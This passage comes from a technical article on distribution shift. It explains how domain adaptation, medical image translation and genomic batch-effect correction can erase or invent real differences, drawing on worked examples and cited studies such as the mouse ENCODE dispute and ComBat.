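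They also trained on all ten digits from one collection and deployed on only five digits from another. Adapting from MNIST to USPS lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 50.0% on digits 0–4, and from 59.5% to 28.2% on digits 5–9. With all ten digits in deployment, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.5%. Adapting from USPS to MNIST hurt accuracy on digits 0–4 but raised it from 30.3% to 37.1% on digits 5–9. So the harm from a change in the mix doesn't always outweigh the benefit of correcting for appearance, even when the change is this large.

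### Looser matching and matching class by class

Adaptation researchers have a good answer to these problems, which is not to make the populations identical. Wu and colleagues propose a relaxed condition under which no region of feature space may be more than $1+\beta$ times as common in deployment as in training. Positives can then become more frequent without the method having to make any of them look like negatives. On the artificial data, several versions of this method reached 99.9%.

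The engineer has to choose $\beta$, and choosing well requires some idea of how much prevalence could have changed. If positives go from 10% to 50% of cases, they become five times as common, so $\beta$ must be at least 4 for a perfect classifier to be possible. But allowing for larger changes in prevalence weakens the guarantee on deployment error, which multiplies the training error by $1+\beta$.

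The method also needs an assumption about the unlabelled data. The simplest version is that deployment cases form clusters, each with a single label and each overlapping with training cases of that label. For example, the training set might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the deployment data medium-sized and large ones. A new disease breaks this assumption because no training cases share its label. The relaxed condition still requires the new disease's features to fall within the range of the training features, so a distance monitor could miss it.

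Class-conditional alignment matches cats with cats and dogs with dogs, and lets their proportions differ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the underlying assumption generalized label shift: within each class, the features have the same distribution in training and deployment. Since the deployment data have no labels, their method first estimates the new proportions:

1. Measure on the training data how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. This gives a confusion matrix $C$.
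2. Record the share $\mu$ of deployment cases that the classifier assigns to each class.
3. Compute $w = C^{-1}\mu$. Each entry of $w$ estimates how many times as common a class is in deployment as in training.
4. Weight the training cases by $w$, and match the deployment features to this reweighted set.

(In practice, the algorithm solves a constrained least-squares problem instead of inverting the matrix, which is numerically unstable.)

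Suppose a classifier catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives. If it flags 47.5% of the deployment cases, the estimated prevalence is $(0.475 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 50\%$, which is correct if the assumption holds. Suppose instead that the known disease has stayed at 10%, but 30% of patients have a new disease, and the classifier flags half of the patients with the new disease. It flags 27% of all cases, and the same formula gives a prevalence of 26%. By this estimate, the known disease has more than doubled, and the method would then match the features of the new disease to those of known classes.

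The calculation assumes that every class in deployment also appears in training. The matrix $C$ must also be invertible, and it is not if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart. Matching lines up the right classes only if the features fall into separate regions, one for each class and the same in both populations. Unlabelled data alone is not enough to confirm this, as the sliding example above shows.

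Reweighting works when its assumptions hold reasonably well. Tachet des Combes and colleagues built 100 digit-recognition tasks with different class mixes. Their reweighted DANN beat ordinary DANN on all 100, by 6.55 percentage points on average. With the true class proportions instead of estimates, the average gain was 8.14 points, so using estimates reduced the gain by only 1.59 points.

Later work has focused on the weak points. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that methods which use a model's own predictions as labels can accumulate errors when its confidence is miscalibrated. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) addresses cases where some of the training collections violate the label-shift assumption. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme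 Label Shift* (2026) allows deployment data to contain classes absent from training and groups them all into one "private" class. Allowing for new classes is sensible for safety, but the method then has to identify unknown inputs well enough to keep them out of the matching.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

The tumour-removal experiment by Cohen and colleagues demonstrates the prevalence argument most clearly, because they varied the prevalence directly. They used 1,700 slices from simulated brain scans, half of them with tumours, and translated one type of MRI image (FLAIR) into another (T1). They trained on 1,400 slices and tested on the other 300, 53% of which showed tumours.

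They compared three training objectives, or losses. CycleGAN trains a translator to produce images that a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish translated images from real ones in the target collection, will classify as real. It also requires that a reverse translator can recover the original scan. The conditional GAN gives the discriminator each translated image with its source, so it needs pairs of scans of the same brain. The L1 loss has no discriminator and penalises the difference between each translated pixel and the true one.

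For each loss, they trained 11 models, with tumours in 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the target images. In place of a doctor, a separate image classifier with 80% accuracy on the test set labelled each translated scan as showing a tumour or not. If translation preserved tumours, the share of scans labelled as showing one would be the same for all 11 models.

| Loss | Tumour share in the training scans | Classifier's tumour rate on the translated test scans |
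|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 50% in the source; 0% to 100% in the target | Rose with the target share; the largest change of the three |
| Conditional GAN | 0% to 100%, equal in source and target | Steadier than CycleGAN, but pixel error varied with the share |
| L1 | 0% to 100%, equal in source and target | The most consistent; large errors only on tumour scans at a 0% share |

The proof predicts the CycleGAN result. A perfect match with an all-healthy target requires the translator to remove every tumour, and a match with an all-tumour target requires it to add one to every healthy scan. Requiring the network to recover the original scan doesn't prevent this, because it can hide the information it needs to do so in the translated image.

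L1 was affected least because it does not reward the output for resembling the target collection as a whole. It predicts each pixel from the nearby part of the source scan, so the number of other scans with tumours matters little as long as training includes some tumour pixels. Even the model trained only on tumour scans could translate healthy ones, probably because tumour scans also contain healthy tissue. The model trained on 0% tumour scans failed because it had no examples of how a tumour should look in the other type of image. Dropping distribution matching therefore protects against changes in prevalence, but not against a class missing from training.

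The comparison between losses is not entirely fair, because only CycleGAN was trained with different tumour shares in its source and target. Its worse result therefore reflects the unpaired data as well as the loss. The classifier was also wrong about one test image in five. But counting tumours may understate the damage, because in some cases the tumour faded when the target's tumour share was low and grew when it was high, even though the classifier gave the right answer for all 33 translations of the scan.

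Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly without tools to verify the translation. They did not object to using such images as extra training data for other models.

### Stains, scanners and diffusion models since 2025

Hospitals now have many tools that make images from different sites look alike. The evidence on whether these tools remove signs of disease or add false ones is mixed, and the results depend heavily on the tool.

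Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of tissue slides. Reinhard's method, a classical version, matches the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel. Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026), in *SemaNorm*, trained a tumour classifier on slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from another. Accuracy was 78.1% without normalisation, 83.2% with Reinhard's method and 85.7% with Macenko's, which separates the colours of the individual stains. On a second set of slides, they ran software that detects cell nuclei before and after normalisation. Only 84% of nuclei still matched after Reinhard's method, and 88% after Macenko's. Both methods recolour pixels without moving them, so the mismatches probably come from the software's response to new colours, not damage to the tissue. An automatic check that uses the same software would still be affected. Their own method, which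 penalises changes to nuclei during training, kept 94% of them and reached 91.6% accuracy.

Harmonisation does the same job for scanners. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) tested it on white-matter lesions, small areas of damage in the brain. They trained a model to outline lesions on scans from one hospital, then ran it on original and harmonised scans from two others, covering all six pairings of training and test hospital. Their own method generally preserved or improved the outlines, while two existing methods, HACA3 and TUMSyn, made them substantially worse in several pairings. Even so, they warn that their method only partly separates disease from scanner style and could treat one as the other.

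Generated stains are riskier, because the network has to produce information that the original image does not show directly. In *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining*, Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026) trained networks to turn a routine stain of mouse liver into one that reveals collagen, the main sign of fibrosis. A medium-sized and a large CycleGAN had nearly the same structural similarity to real images, 0.334 and 0.342, but their average errors in the share of tissue made of collagen were 0.8 and 8.5 percentage points. The test set had only five animals, so the exact ratio between these errors is uncertain.

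They also checked whether disagreement among ten copies of a model could serve as a warning of translation error. As a stand-in for that error, they measured how much each image changed when translated to the other stain and back. Disagreement correlated moderately with this measure for the GAN-based models (0.50 to 0.66). For the diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, the correlation was −0.03, so disagreement was not a useful warning of this error.

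Other studies found little harm. *VS-DDPM* (2026) used a diffusion model to generate a missing type of brain MRI, and the overlap score for tumour outlines fell by only 4.5% compared with using all the real scans. In *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025), pathologists who did not know which images were virtual gave the virtual stains an average quality score of 2.67 and the chemical stains 2.60. *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* (2025) credits adversarial training, which caused trouble for CycleGAN, with better preservation of pathology in a blind expert review. These results make it hard to argue that image translation is generally harmful.

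However, average scores can hide failures in the places that matter most. *HistDiT* (2026) describes an earlier stain translator that improved standard image-quality scores but washed out the most strongly stained regions. *Unified MRI Brain Image Translation via Hierarchical Tumor Structure Comparison* (2026) found that translators which ignore tumour structure render tumours poorly, and that including that structure in the training objective helps. Measures that compare whole collections of images are especially poor safeguards. *HalluGen* (2025) deliberately inserted false structures into brain scans. The altered scans scored about as well for realism as unaltered reconstructions, even though the overlap of tissue outlines in the altered regions fell by 50%.

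Many evaluations of harmonisation also keep the mix of cases fixed by design. In *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026), one person was scanned at 116 sites, and harmonisation significantly reduced the differences between the scans. Because the brain is the same every time, this is an excellent test of whether a method removes scanner effects, but it does not test what the method does when one hospital has more tumours than another. Testing that would require varying the share of reference scans that show disease, as Cohen and colleagues did, and checking whether individual lesions survive harmonisation.

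## Confounded batches in genomics

Cohen and colleagues varied the share of tumours in their target images themselves, so they knew what had changed. Researchers who compare data from two hospitals or two laboratory runs usually don't have that knowledge. If the equipment and the patients both differ, the data may not contain enough information to separate the two effects. Genomics has an unusually well-documented example, a public dispute over whether a mouse heart is more like a human heart or a mouse liver.

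### One difference with two possible causes

Suppose a laboratory measures the activity of one gene in 20 patients and 20 controls. It processes all the patients in one batch and all the controls in another:

| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Batch 2 | 0 | 20 |

Let $\beta$ be the effect of the disease on the gene, and let $\gamma$ be the amount that batch 1 adds to every measurement, relative to batch 2. If the baseline is $\alpha$, patients average $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ and controls average $\alpha$, apart from noise. The observed difference is therefore

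$$D = \beta + \gamma.$$

If $D$ is 5, the disease could account for all of it, or the batch could. The disease could even lower the gene's activity by 4 while the batch raises it by 9. All of these splits predict the same data, so no statistical method can choose between them without outside information, and statisticians call $\beta$ not identifiable. Testing 2,000 patients and 2,000 controls would measure $D$ more precisely but would not reduce the uncertainty about the split.

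Oytam and colleagues give the same sum for a comparison of two treatments and warn that the batch term is typically larger. They describe this design as extreme but not uncommon.

### What a few shared samples make possible

Now suppose the laboratory puts 18 patients and 2 controls in batch 1, and 2 patients and 18 controls in batch 2. The baseline is 10, the disease adds 2, and batch 1 adds 3. Apart from noise, patients average 15 and controls 13 in batch 1, while patients average 12 and controls 10 in batch 2. The difference within each batch is 2, which matches the true effect of the disease.

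An analyst who ignores the batches overestimates the disease's effect, because most of the patients are in the batch with higher readings. The patients average 14.7 and the controls 10.3, so the disease seems to add 4.4. Centring each batch, which means subtracting its mean from all its samples, leads to an underestimate. The mean of batch 1 is high partly because the batch contains so many patients, so subtracting it also removes some of the disease's effect, and the difference falls to 0.72.

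| Patients and controls in batch 1 | In batch 2 | Difference, ignoring batches | Difference after centring | Difference within batches | Samples in a balanced design with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 15 and 5 | 5 and 15 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 18 and 2 | 2 and 18 | 4.4 | 0.72 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 20 and 0 | 0 and 20 | 5.0 | 0 | Cannot be computed | 0 |

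The last column uses a formula from *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences…* (2015), by Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig. If batch $i$ contains $n_{iA}$ samples from one group and $n_{iB}$ from the other, its contribution to the effective sample size is

$$\nu_i = \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}.$$

The variance of the estimated difference is the noise variance divided by the sum of these contributions, and a batch with only one group contributes nothing. With 18 samples from one group and 2 from the other, $\nu_i$ is 1.8, so the two batches sum to 3.6, compared with 10 for the balanced design.

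The within-batch comparison also assumes that the batch adds the same amount to patients and controls. With only two controls in batch 1, the analyst can hardly check this.

In the balanced design, centring is safe and still worthwhile. The batch effect does not bias the comparison, but it adds variation within each group, which can hide real differences. Nygaard and colleagues show that centring can also create false differences when there are more than two groups and the design is uneven. If two groups are truly equal but one shares its batch with a third, lower group, subtracting the batch mean moves the two equal groups apart.

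### How ComBat corrects a batch

ComBat, a widely used correction method from 2007, refines the mean-and-spread matching described earlier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*, write its model for gene $g$ in sample $j$ of batch $i$ as

$$Y_{ijg} = \alpha_g + X\beta_g + \gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}\,\varepsilon_{ijg}.$$

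Here $\alpha_g$ is the gene's usual activity, $X\beta_g$ is the effect of known groups such as patients and controls, and $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ is noise. The batch shifts the gene by $\gamma_{ig}$ and multiplies its noise by $\delta_{ig}$. The correction has five steps:

1. For each gene, estimate the usual activity, a shift for each batch and the effect of any groups that the analyst has named.
2. Subtract the usual activity and the group effects. From what remains, calculate a shift and a scale for each batch.
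3. Compare all the genes in a batch. ComBat assumes that their shifts follow a normal distribution and their scales an inverse-gamma distribution (a standard choice for positive quantities), and it estimates both distributions from the data.
4. Move each gene's shift and scale towards the typical values for the batch. This is called shrinkage.
5. Subtract the shrunken shift, divide by the shrunken scale, and add back the usual activity and the group effects.

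Shrinkage matters most in small batches, where a few unusual samples can distort the estimates for a single gene. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the variance of the true shifts across genes is 0.25. In a batch of $n$ samples, a gene's own estimated shift gets a weight of $0.25n/(0.25n + 1)$, and the typical shift gets the rest. If a gene's estimated shift is 3 and the typical shift is 1, ComBat uses a shift of 2 with four samples and about 2.8 with 40.

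If the groups are named in step 1, ComBat estimates the difference between them mainly by comparing samples within batches, and restores it at the end. Otherwise, it treats part of the difference as batch shift and removes it, as in the centring example. Naming the groups works only if some batches contain more than one group. Shrinkage doesn't help with full confounding either, because the typical shift in an all-patient batch also mixes the effects of disease and processing.

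ComBat can remove a lot of variation even when there is little sign of a batch effect. Oytam and colleagues applied it to a dataset with a clear batch effect and to another in which a separate statistical test found little evidence of one. It removed 48% of the variance from the first and 49% from the second, so the amount it removes does not reliably indicate the size of the batch effect. Oytam and colleagues' own method, set to accept a 5% risk of overcorrection, removed 37% and 17%. They had no independent record of which variation was biological, so these numbers do not show how much biological variation ComBat removed.

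### The mouse ENCODE dispute

In late 2014 the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome, reported that gene activity in human and mouse tissues clusters by species more than by tissue. For example, gene activity in a mouse heart was more like that in a mouse brain or liver than that in a human heart (Madhusoodanan, *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?*). Earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. If the new result was right, it raised doubts about how well mice can stand in for humans in medical research.

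The consortium knew that comparing data from different laboratories was risky. It therefore relied on new data from 13 tissues in each species, which a single laboratory had collected using one protocol for preparing the RNA. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, obtained the names of the sequence files from the consortium and worked out how the laboratory had run the samples. Lines in these files record the sequencing machine, the run, the flow cell (the slide that holds the samples) and the lane on it. They showed five batches:

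| Batches | Species | Difference between the batches |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Human only | Different lanes of the same flow cell |
| Two | Mouse only | Different machines |
| One | Both | Not applicable |

The mixed batch held only four of the 26 samples: human brain, human pancreas, mouse brain and mouse spleen. Brain was therefore the only tissue sequenced from both species in the same batch. Gilad announced the problem on Twitter in about a dozen posts before the paper appeared.

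Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the consortium's clusters. They then ran ComBat with batch, species and tissue in the model, and the samples clustered mostly by tissue. They also examined the principal components, the main directions in which the samples vary. The first five together accounted for 56% of the variation, and none of them separated the species. The sixth did, but it accounted for only 6%. The other choices they tested, such as how to count gene activity or measure distances between samples, made little difference.

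However, they did not claim to have settled the question. They acknowledged that removing the batch effect had also removed most of the species effect, and they called the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". They also admitted that they found clustering by tissue more intuitive and would have accepted most reasonable analyses that supported it.

The reviewers, whose reports the journal published with the paper, made the same point. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, wrote that correcting for batch in this design would inevitably remove the species signal, so the corrected plots only illustrated the flaw in the design. Rafael Irizarry, a biostatistician at Harvard, asked why anyone should apply ComBat here. He suggested comparing the mouse samples from the two machines, and the human samples from the two lanes, to get a lower bound on the size of the batch effects. Gilad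 agreed that correction was "futile" in this design, but argued that the consortium had to rule out a technical explanation for its surprising result.

The consortium replied that researchers who normalise away the differences between species will not see them. Its main paper had already shown that normalising each species separately made the samples cluster by tissue. It also cited an earlier multi-laboratory study in which the sequencing lane mattered less than how technicians prepared the samples. This kind of argument is legitimate, because researchers can identify one effect if they have outside evidence about the size of the other. But Gilad pointed out that most of the human and mouse samples had been sequenced on different machines, so evidence about lanes was not enough.

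The consortium then prepared 24 of the 26 samples again, sequenced them with both species in the same lanes, and reported that they still clustered by species. Gilad analysed the new data and found that matching human and mouse tissues had become more alike. The correlation between their positions on the first principal component rose from 0.40 in the old data to 0.64 in the new data, or 0.89 without two tissues that had quality problems. The sequencing batches had evidently affected the original result, though the two sides still disagreed about the conclusion.

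Mixing the species in each lane removed one confounding cause but left several that arose before sequencing. Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist and reviewer, noted that the human tissues came from recently deceased organ donors, while the mice were 10-week-old littermates. Age, preservation and decay after death could all be mistaken for effects of species. Mick Watson, another reviewer, found much more ribosomal RNA in the human samples, which suggested that technicians had extracted the RNA differently.

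The corrected result also depends on earlier processing. In *A graph-based algorithm for RNA-seq data normalization* (Tran, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2020), the same 26 samples clustered mostly by species when ComBat was applied to the raw gene counts. When Tran and colleagues rescaled the counts to make samples comparable before applying ComBat, the samples clustered mostly by tissue with all five rescaling methods they tried. Rescaling first is standard practice, so the second result deserves more weight, but the data alone could not confirm that it was right.

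### Evidence from other laboratories

Independent data could answer the question better than another correction. Sudmant, Alexis and Burge (2015), in *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies*, combined both versions of the consortium's data with two earlier studies and a large collection of human tissues. Together these covered 11 species. They processed everything in the same way, then checked whether each sample was closest to the same tissue in another species or to a different tissue in its own. The ranges below cover several ways of normalising the data and measuring distance:

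| Data | Samples closest to the same tissue in another species |
|---|---|
| Two earlier studies | 79–98% |
| Consortium, original sequencing | 26–50% |
| Consortium, second sequencing | 41–67% |

These comparisons still included pairs of samples from the same study, which might share a batch effect. Sudmant and colleagues repeated the test on five tissues that all the studies had measured, comparing only samples from different studies. A human heart and a mouse heart from different laboratories share no batch, so a batch effect is unlikely to make them alike. At least 90% of samples clustered by tissue when the test used the earlier studies, the human collection and the consortium's second sequencing, and 70% to 80% did in comparisons that included the original sequencing. This is strong evidence that each of these five tissues resembles the same tissue in another species more than it resembles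 other tissues in its own species.

The meta-analysis also partly vindicated the consortium. The consortium's full set of tissues included several that are naturally similar, and the independent human collection showed the same similarity. More than half of them fell into groups within which tissues differ less than the same tissue typically does between species separated by 80 million years of evolution, roughly the gap between humans and mice. For tissues like these, some clustering by species is expected even without a batch effect, so how samples cluster depends on which tissues researchers choose. Researchers could not have learned this from the original or ComBat-corrected clusters without data from elsewhere.

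### False confidence after protecting a difference

In the partly unbalanced example with 18 and 2 samples, protecting the group difference would restore the correct average difference of 2. But Nygaard and colleagues showed that doing this can make researchers far too confident in the result.

The trouble comes from correcting the data and testing it in separate steps. The analyst first estimates the batch effects and subtracts them, then runs a standard test that treats the corrected data as if the batches had never existed. But the estimated batch effects contain errors, and each error moves every sample in its batch by the same amount. If most patients are in one batch and most controls in the other, these errors look like a difference between patients and controls.

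By the formula above, the test in the 18-and-2 design assumes an effective sample size of 10 when it is really 3.6. Its standard error is therefore only $\sqrt{3.6/10} = 0.6$ times as large as it should be. In large samples, this would raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to about 24%. Making every batch ten times larger would multiply both the assumed and the real effective sample sizes by ten, so the false-positive rate would stay at about 24%.

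Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this by taking an example from ComBat's documentation, replacing the gene measurements with random numbers and following the instructions. The tests produced too many small p-values, even though there were no real differences to find. In a second simulation, they divided two groups between two batches in ratios of 1:5 and 5:1, and added batch effects to 10% of 20,000 genes. The problem persisted when they increased the sample from 12 to 120 and then 1,200.

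They also reanalysed two published datasets:

| Comparison | Findings after ComBat with protection | Findings with batch included in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple sclerosis drug and its generic version | 2,011 genes | 11 genes |
| Cells with one gene suppressed, and controls | 1,003 probes | 377 probes |

The drug study had 34 samples of the original drug and 11 of the generic, spread over 17 batches, several of which contained only one of the two. A probe is a spot on a measuring chip that detects a particular gene sequence. Both columns use a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the findings. The large drop from 2,011 findings suggests that most of them were unreliable. But nobody knows the true number of affected genes, and the original researchers had processed their data somewhat differently.

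Imbalance probably explains less of the drop in the second dataset. The two groups had 6 and 2 samples in one batch, 3 and 4 in another, and 9 and 6 in the third. The formula gives an effective sample size of 6.8, close to the 7.2 that the test assumes, so other differences between the two analyses, such as ComBat's adjustment of spread, must also have contributed. Nygaard and colleagues found no huge difference between the p-value distributions, but small changes in p-values can greatly change how many results pass a cutoff.

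Their main advice is to spread the groups evenly across batches. If it is too late for that, they recommend including batch in the final statistical model, so that uncertainty about the batch effects carries through to the result.

### Accounting for the correlations that correction creates

Including batch in the final model is not always possible, since some later analyses need a single corrected dataset. Li and colleagues therefore kept the two steps but changed the second. Subtracting an estimated batch effect makes the corrected samples depend on one another, because the estimate uses all the samples in the batch. The pattern of correlations follows from the design and can be computed from a list of which sample was in which group and batch. Their method, ComBat+Cor, works as follows:

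1. Correct the data with ordinary ComBat.
2. Compute the correlation matrix that the correction has created. Add a small amount of artificial noise, because the matrix cannot be inverted otherwise.
3. Compare the groups using generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows for correlated samples.

They tested this on simulated data with the design of a real bladder-cancer study. Its five batches contained 11 and 0, 14 and 4, 0 and 4, 0 and 5, and 15 and 4 samples of cancer and control tissue. Of 20,000 simulated genes, 2,000 truly differed between the groups. With small batch effects, the results were:

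| Method | False-positive rate | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% | 97.3% |
| Batch included in the final model | 5.1% | 98.5% |
| ComBat, then an ordinary test | 18.3% | 99.6% |
| ComBat+Cor | 4.8% | 98.6% |

When the researchers set the tests to allow 5% false discoveries, ordinary ComBat reported 3,264 genes, of which 1,286 (39.4%) were false. ComBat+Cor reported 2,001, of which 75 (3.7%) were false.

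ComBat+Cor works in this setting, but simply including batch in the final model works about as well. ComBat+Cor does better than that method when batches differ greatly in spread, even if their averages differ only a little. In that case, including batch in the model gave a false-positive rate of 8.1% and detected 90.0% of real differences, compared with 0.6% and 94.0% for ComBat+Cor. But ordinary ComBat detected 98.2%, with a false-positive rate of 3.4%, so Li and colleagues advise against ComBat+Cor for such data. ComBat+Cor's performance also depends on the amount of artificial noise, and with far too little it detected only 18% of real differences in one test.

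Analysis of the multiple sclerosis data found 1,928 genes with ordinary ComBat and none with ComBat+Cor. For a tuberculosis dataset with several hundred patients, the numbers were 9,659 and 8,403, so ComBat+Cor does not generally eliminate findings. It cannot fix a fully confounded design, where the effective sample size is zero and modelling the correlations adds no information about which part of the difference is biological.

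### Deployment as a confounded design

A deployment that differs from training in both its equipment and its population has the same two-by-two table as the patients and controls above, with one batch per condition:

| | Training population | Changed population |
|---|---|---|
| Training equipment | Training data | No data |
| New equipment | No data | Deployment data |

In the X-ray example, the new scanner and the new disease arrived in the same week. The difference between that week's average brightness and the training average is the scanner's effect plus the effect of the change in patients. Matching the averages treats the whole difference as the scanner's effect. A monitor that compares unmatched images with the training data can detect the total difference, but it can't separate the two effects either. An engineer who reads every such alarm as a sign of new patients assumes that none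 of the difference comes from the scanner.

More images or a better matching algorithm would not help, for the same reason that 2,000 patients per batch would not. ComBat can adjust the other batches to a fixed reference batch, which is very close to matching deployment data to training statistics. It can also protect a group difference, but the engineer cannot use that option because they have no label for a disease that nobody has identified, and no batch contains both populations.

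Most of that week's patients probably resemble those in the training data, and an engineer may reasonably assume that they account for most of the average. This is outside information, like the consortium's evidence about lanes, and the images alone cannot confirm it. If the scanner had arrived a month before the disease, that month's images would fill the lower-left cell of the table, and the hospital could use them to estimate the scanner's effect separately. Laboratories can fill the cell deliberately by running identical reference samples in every batch.

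## Real biology lost to overcorrection in genomics

Putting patients and controls in every batch prevents confounding, but processing can still remove real differences. A normalisation step may assume something false about the cells, or a flexible alignment method may pull together cells that differ. Biologists have documented both problems, sometimes with an independent record of what the correction removed.

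### Equal totals and the c-Myc case

A sequencing machine reads only some of the RNA fragments it receives, and the number of reads varies between runs for technical reasons. Analysts therefore usually scale the counts so that every sample has the same total. Many laboratories also load the same weight of RNA for each sample. Both steps assume that all the cells contain about the same amount of RNA.

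In 2012 Jakob Lovén, Richard Young and colleagues at the Whitehead Institute showed how badly this assumption can fail. They compared cells with high and low levels of c-Myc, a gene regulator that is abundant in aggressive cancers. According to Lab Manager's *Scientists identify major flaw in standard approach to global gene expression analysis*, different methods of analysis gave very different results. The cells with more c-Myc contained much more RNA, and the common methods had hidden this. To measure the difference, the team added synthetic RNA to each sample in proportion to its number of cells, as described in Young's data record, *Revisiting Global Gene Expression Analysis (Microarray)*. This gave them a reference that c-Myc could not affect.

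*The Influence of the Global Gene Expression Shift on Downstream Analyses* (Xu and Zhang, 2016) puts the overall rise in gene expression at about two- to threefold.

An example with three genes shows why scaling hides such a rise. Suppose that c-Myc doubles the activity of every gene:

| Gene | Low c-Myc, molecules per cell | High c-Myc, molecules per cell | High c-Myc, scaled to a total of 1,000 |
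|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| C | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The last column equals the first column of counts, so the scaled data show no change. If a gene's true activity rises by a factor $f$ and the total rises by a factor $F$, its scaled value changes by a factor of $f/F$. A gene that rises by half while the total doubles therefore seems to fall by a quarter.

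If genes A and B double but C stays at 600, the total rises to 1,400, and scaling it back to 1,000 makes C appear to fall from 600 to 429. Another common method compares each gene with its typical level across samples and divides the sample by the median of these ratios. This keeps a few extreme genes from distorting the result, but it assumes that most genes don't change. Here two of the three genes changed, so the method would show A and B as unchanged and C as halved.

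Loading equal weights of RNA causes the same loss before anyone records data. In an example by Xu and Zhang, a laboratory uses 2,000 control cells. If the test cells contain twice as much RNA, an equal weight comes from only 1,000 of them, and every gene's reading is half what it would be for 2,000 cells. Software cannot correct this without a record of how many cells were used. David Orlando, a member of Young's laboratory, told Lab Manager that public databases held over 750,000 expression datasets, that most lacked this information, and that it was unclear whether anyone could re-examine them. The review *20 years of stemness* (2025) describes equal loading and scaling to read depth as still standard.

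The size of the c-Myc effect is less certain than the flaw in the method. *Replication Study* (Lewis, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) repeated a related 2012 experiment on lymphoma cells, which had found that total RNA per cell rose 1.29-fold. In the replication, it rose 1.14-fold in cells grown in one lot of serum, which was not statistically significant, and a significant 1.43-fold in cells grown in another. Most gene-activity studies measure messenger RNA, which makes up only about a tenth of a cell's RNA and so can rise by more than the total. Biologists also disagree about whether c-Myc amplifies active genes directly or switches particular genes on and off, with the general rise as a side effect, but scaling would hide the rise in either case.

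Good predictions do not show that normalisation has preserved the biology. Xu and Zhang took 20 cancer datasets, roughly doubled every gene's activity in one group, usually the cancer samples, and compared the results with those from the original data. Classifiers could still distinguish cancer from normal samples, sometimes more easily than before, but they could rely on very different genes. When the researchers ranked genes by fold change, 70% to 90% of the top genes were the same with and without the doubling, but very few were the same when they used statistical tests.

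### Thousands of rising genes in yeast

In *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins*, Athanasiadou, Neymotin and colleagues (2019) show this especially clearly by analysing the same yeast data with and without the false assumption. They grew yeast at three controlled rates, took ten million cells from each culture and added a fixed amount of synthetic RNA. Measured against the synthetic RNA, 4,200 of 7,468 transcripts changed with growth rate, and 95% of those rose as the yeast grew faster. A typical rising transcript was 2.7 times as abundant at the fastest rate as at the slowest.

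They then normalised the same data with the median method, compared the fastest and slowest cultures, and found 1,118 changed transcripts, 566 up and 552 down. The two analyses used different statistical tests, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the difference in direction is clear. Dividing by the median sets the typical gene's change to zero, so genes that rose less than the typical gene appear to fall.

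The normalised data looked sound. The samples formed three clear groups, one for each growth rate, and the variation within each sample was small. Athanasiadou and colleagues note that a researcher who did not expect a general rise would find these results entirely consistent with a constant total and a few regulated genes.

A further attempt to clean the data removed almost all the changes, leaving only 44 changed transcripts. The researchers applied a noise-removal method and set it to treat the synthetic RNA as constant. But the earlier scaling had already made the synthetic RNA appear to fall as the yeast grew faster, so the method treated the effect of growth as noise.

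### How single-cell methods pull batches together

Normalisation by totals applies one factor to a whole sample. Corrections for single-cell sequencing, which measures gene activity in thousands of separate cells, are much more flexible. Two batches may contain different proportions of each cell type, and the technical effect may differ between types, so subtracting one average per batch would repeat the centring error described earlier. Researchers instead try to find cells of the same type in different batches and align those.

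The method of mutual nearest neighbours (MNN) does this in three steps:

1. For each cell, find the $k$ most similar cells in the other batch.
2. Keep the pairs in which each cell is on the other's list. Assume that both cells in a pair are of the same kind, so that the difference between them is a batch effect.
3. Correct each cell by the average difference among nearby pairs.

Suppose batch 1 contains 100 resting immune cells with readings near 0. In batch 2, the equipment adds 1 to every reading and activation adds 5, so resting cells read about 1 and activated cells about 6. If batch 2 has 50 resting cells and $k$ is 5, resting cells pair only with resting cells. The method then subtracts 1 from every reading in batch 2, which correctly leaves the activated cells at about 5.

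But if batch 2 has only 10 resting cells and $k$ is 20, half of the list for every cell in batch 1 must be activated cells. This produces 200 correct pairs and 200 wrong ones. All the pairs near the activated cells have a difference of about 6, so the method moves these cells to 0, where they look like resting cells. If batch 2 has no resting cells, every pair is wrong whatever the value of $k$. MNN can therefore preserve a state that occurs in only one batch, but only if both batches have enough ordinary cells to align them.

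Seurat, a widely used software package, also relies on mutual neighbours, called anchors. It first projects the cells onto patterns of gene activity that the batches share. A state that exists in only one batch contributes little to those patterns, so the projection may weaken its signal before any anchors are found.

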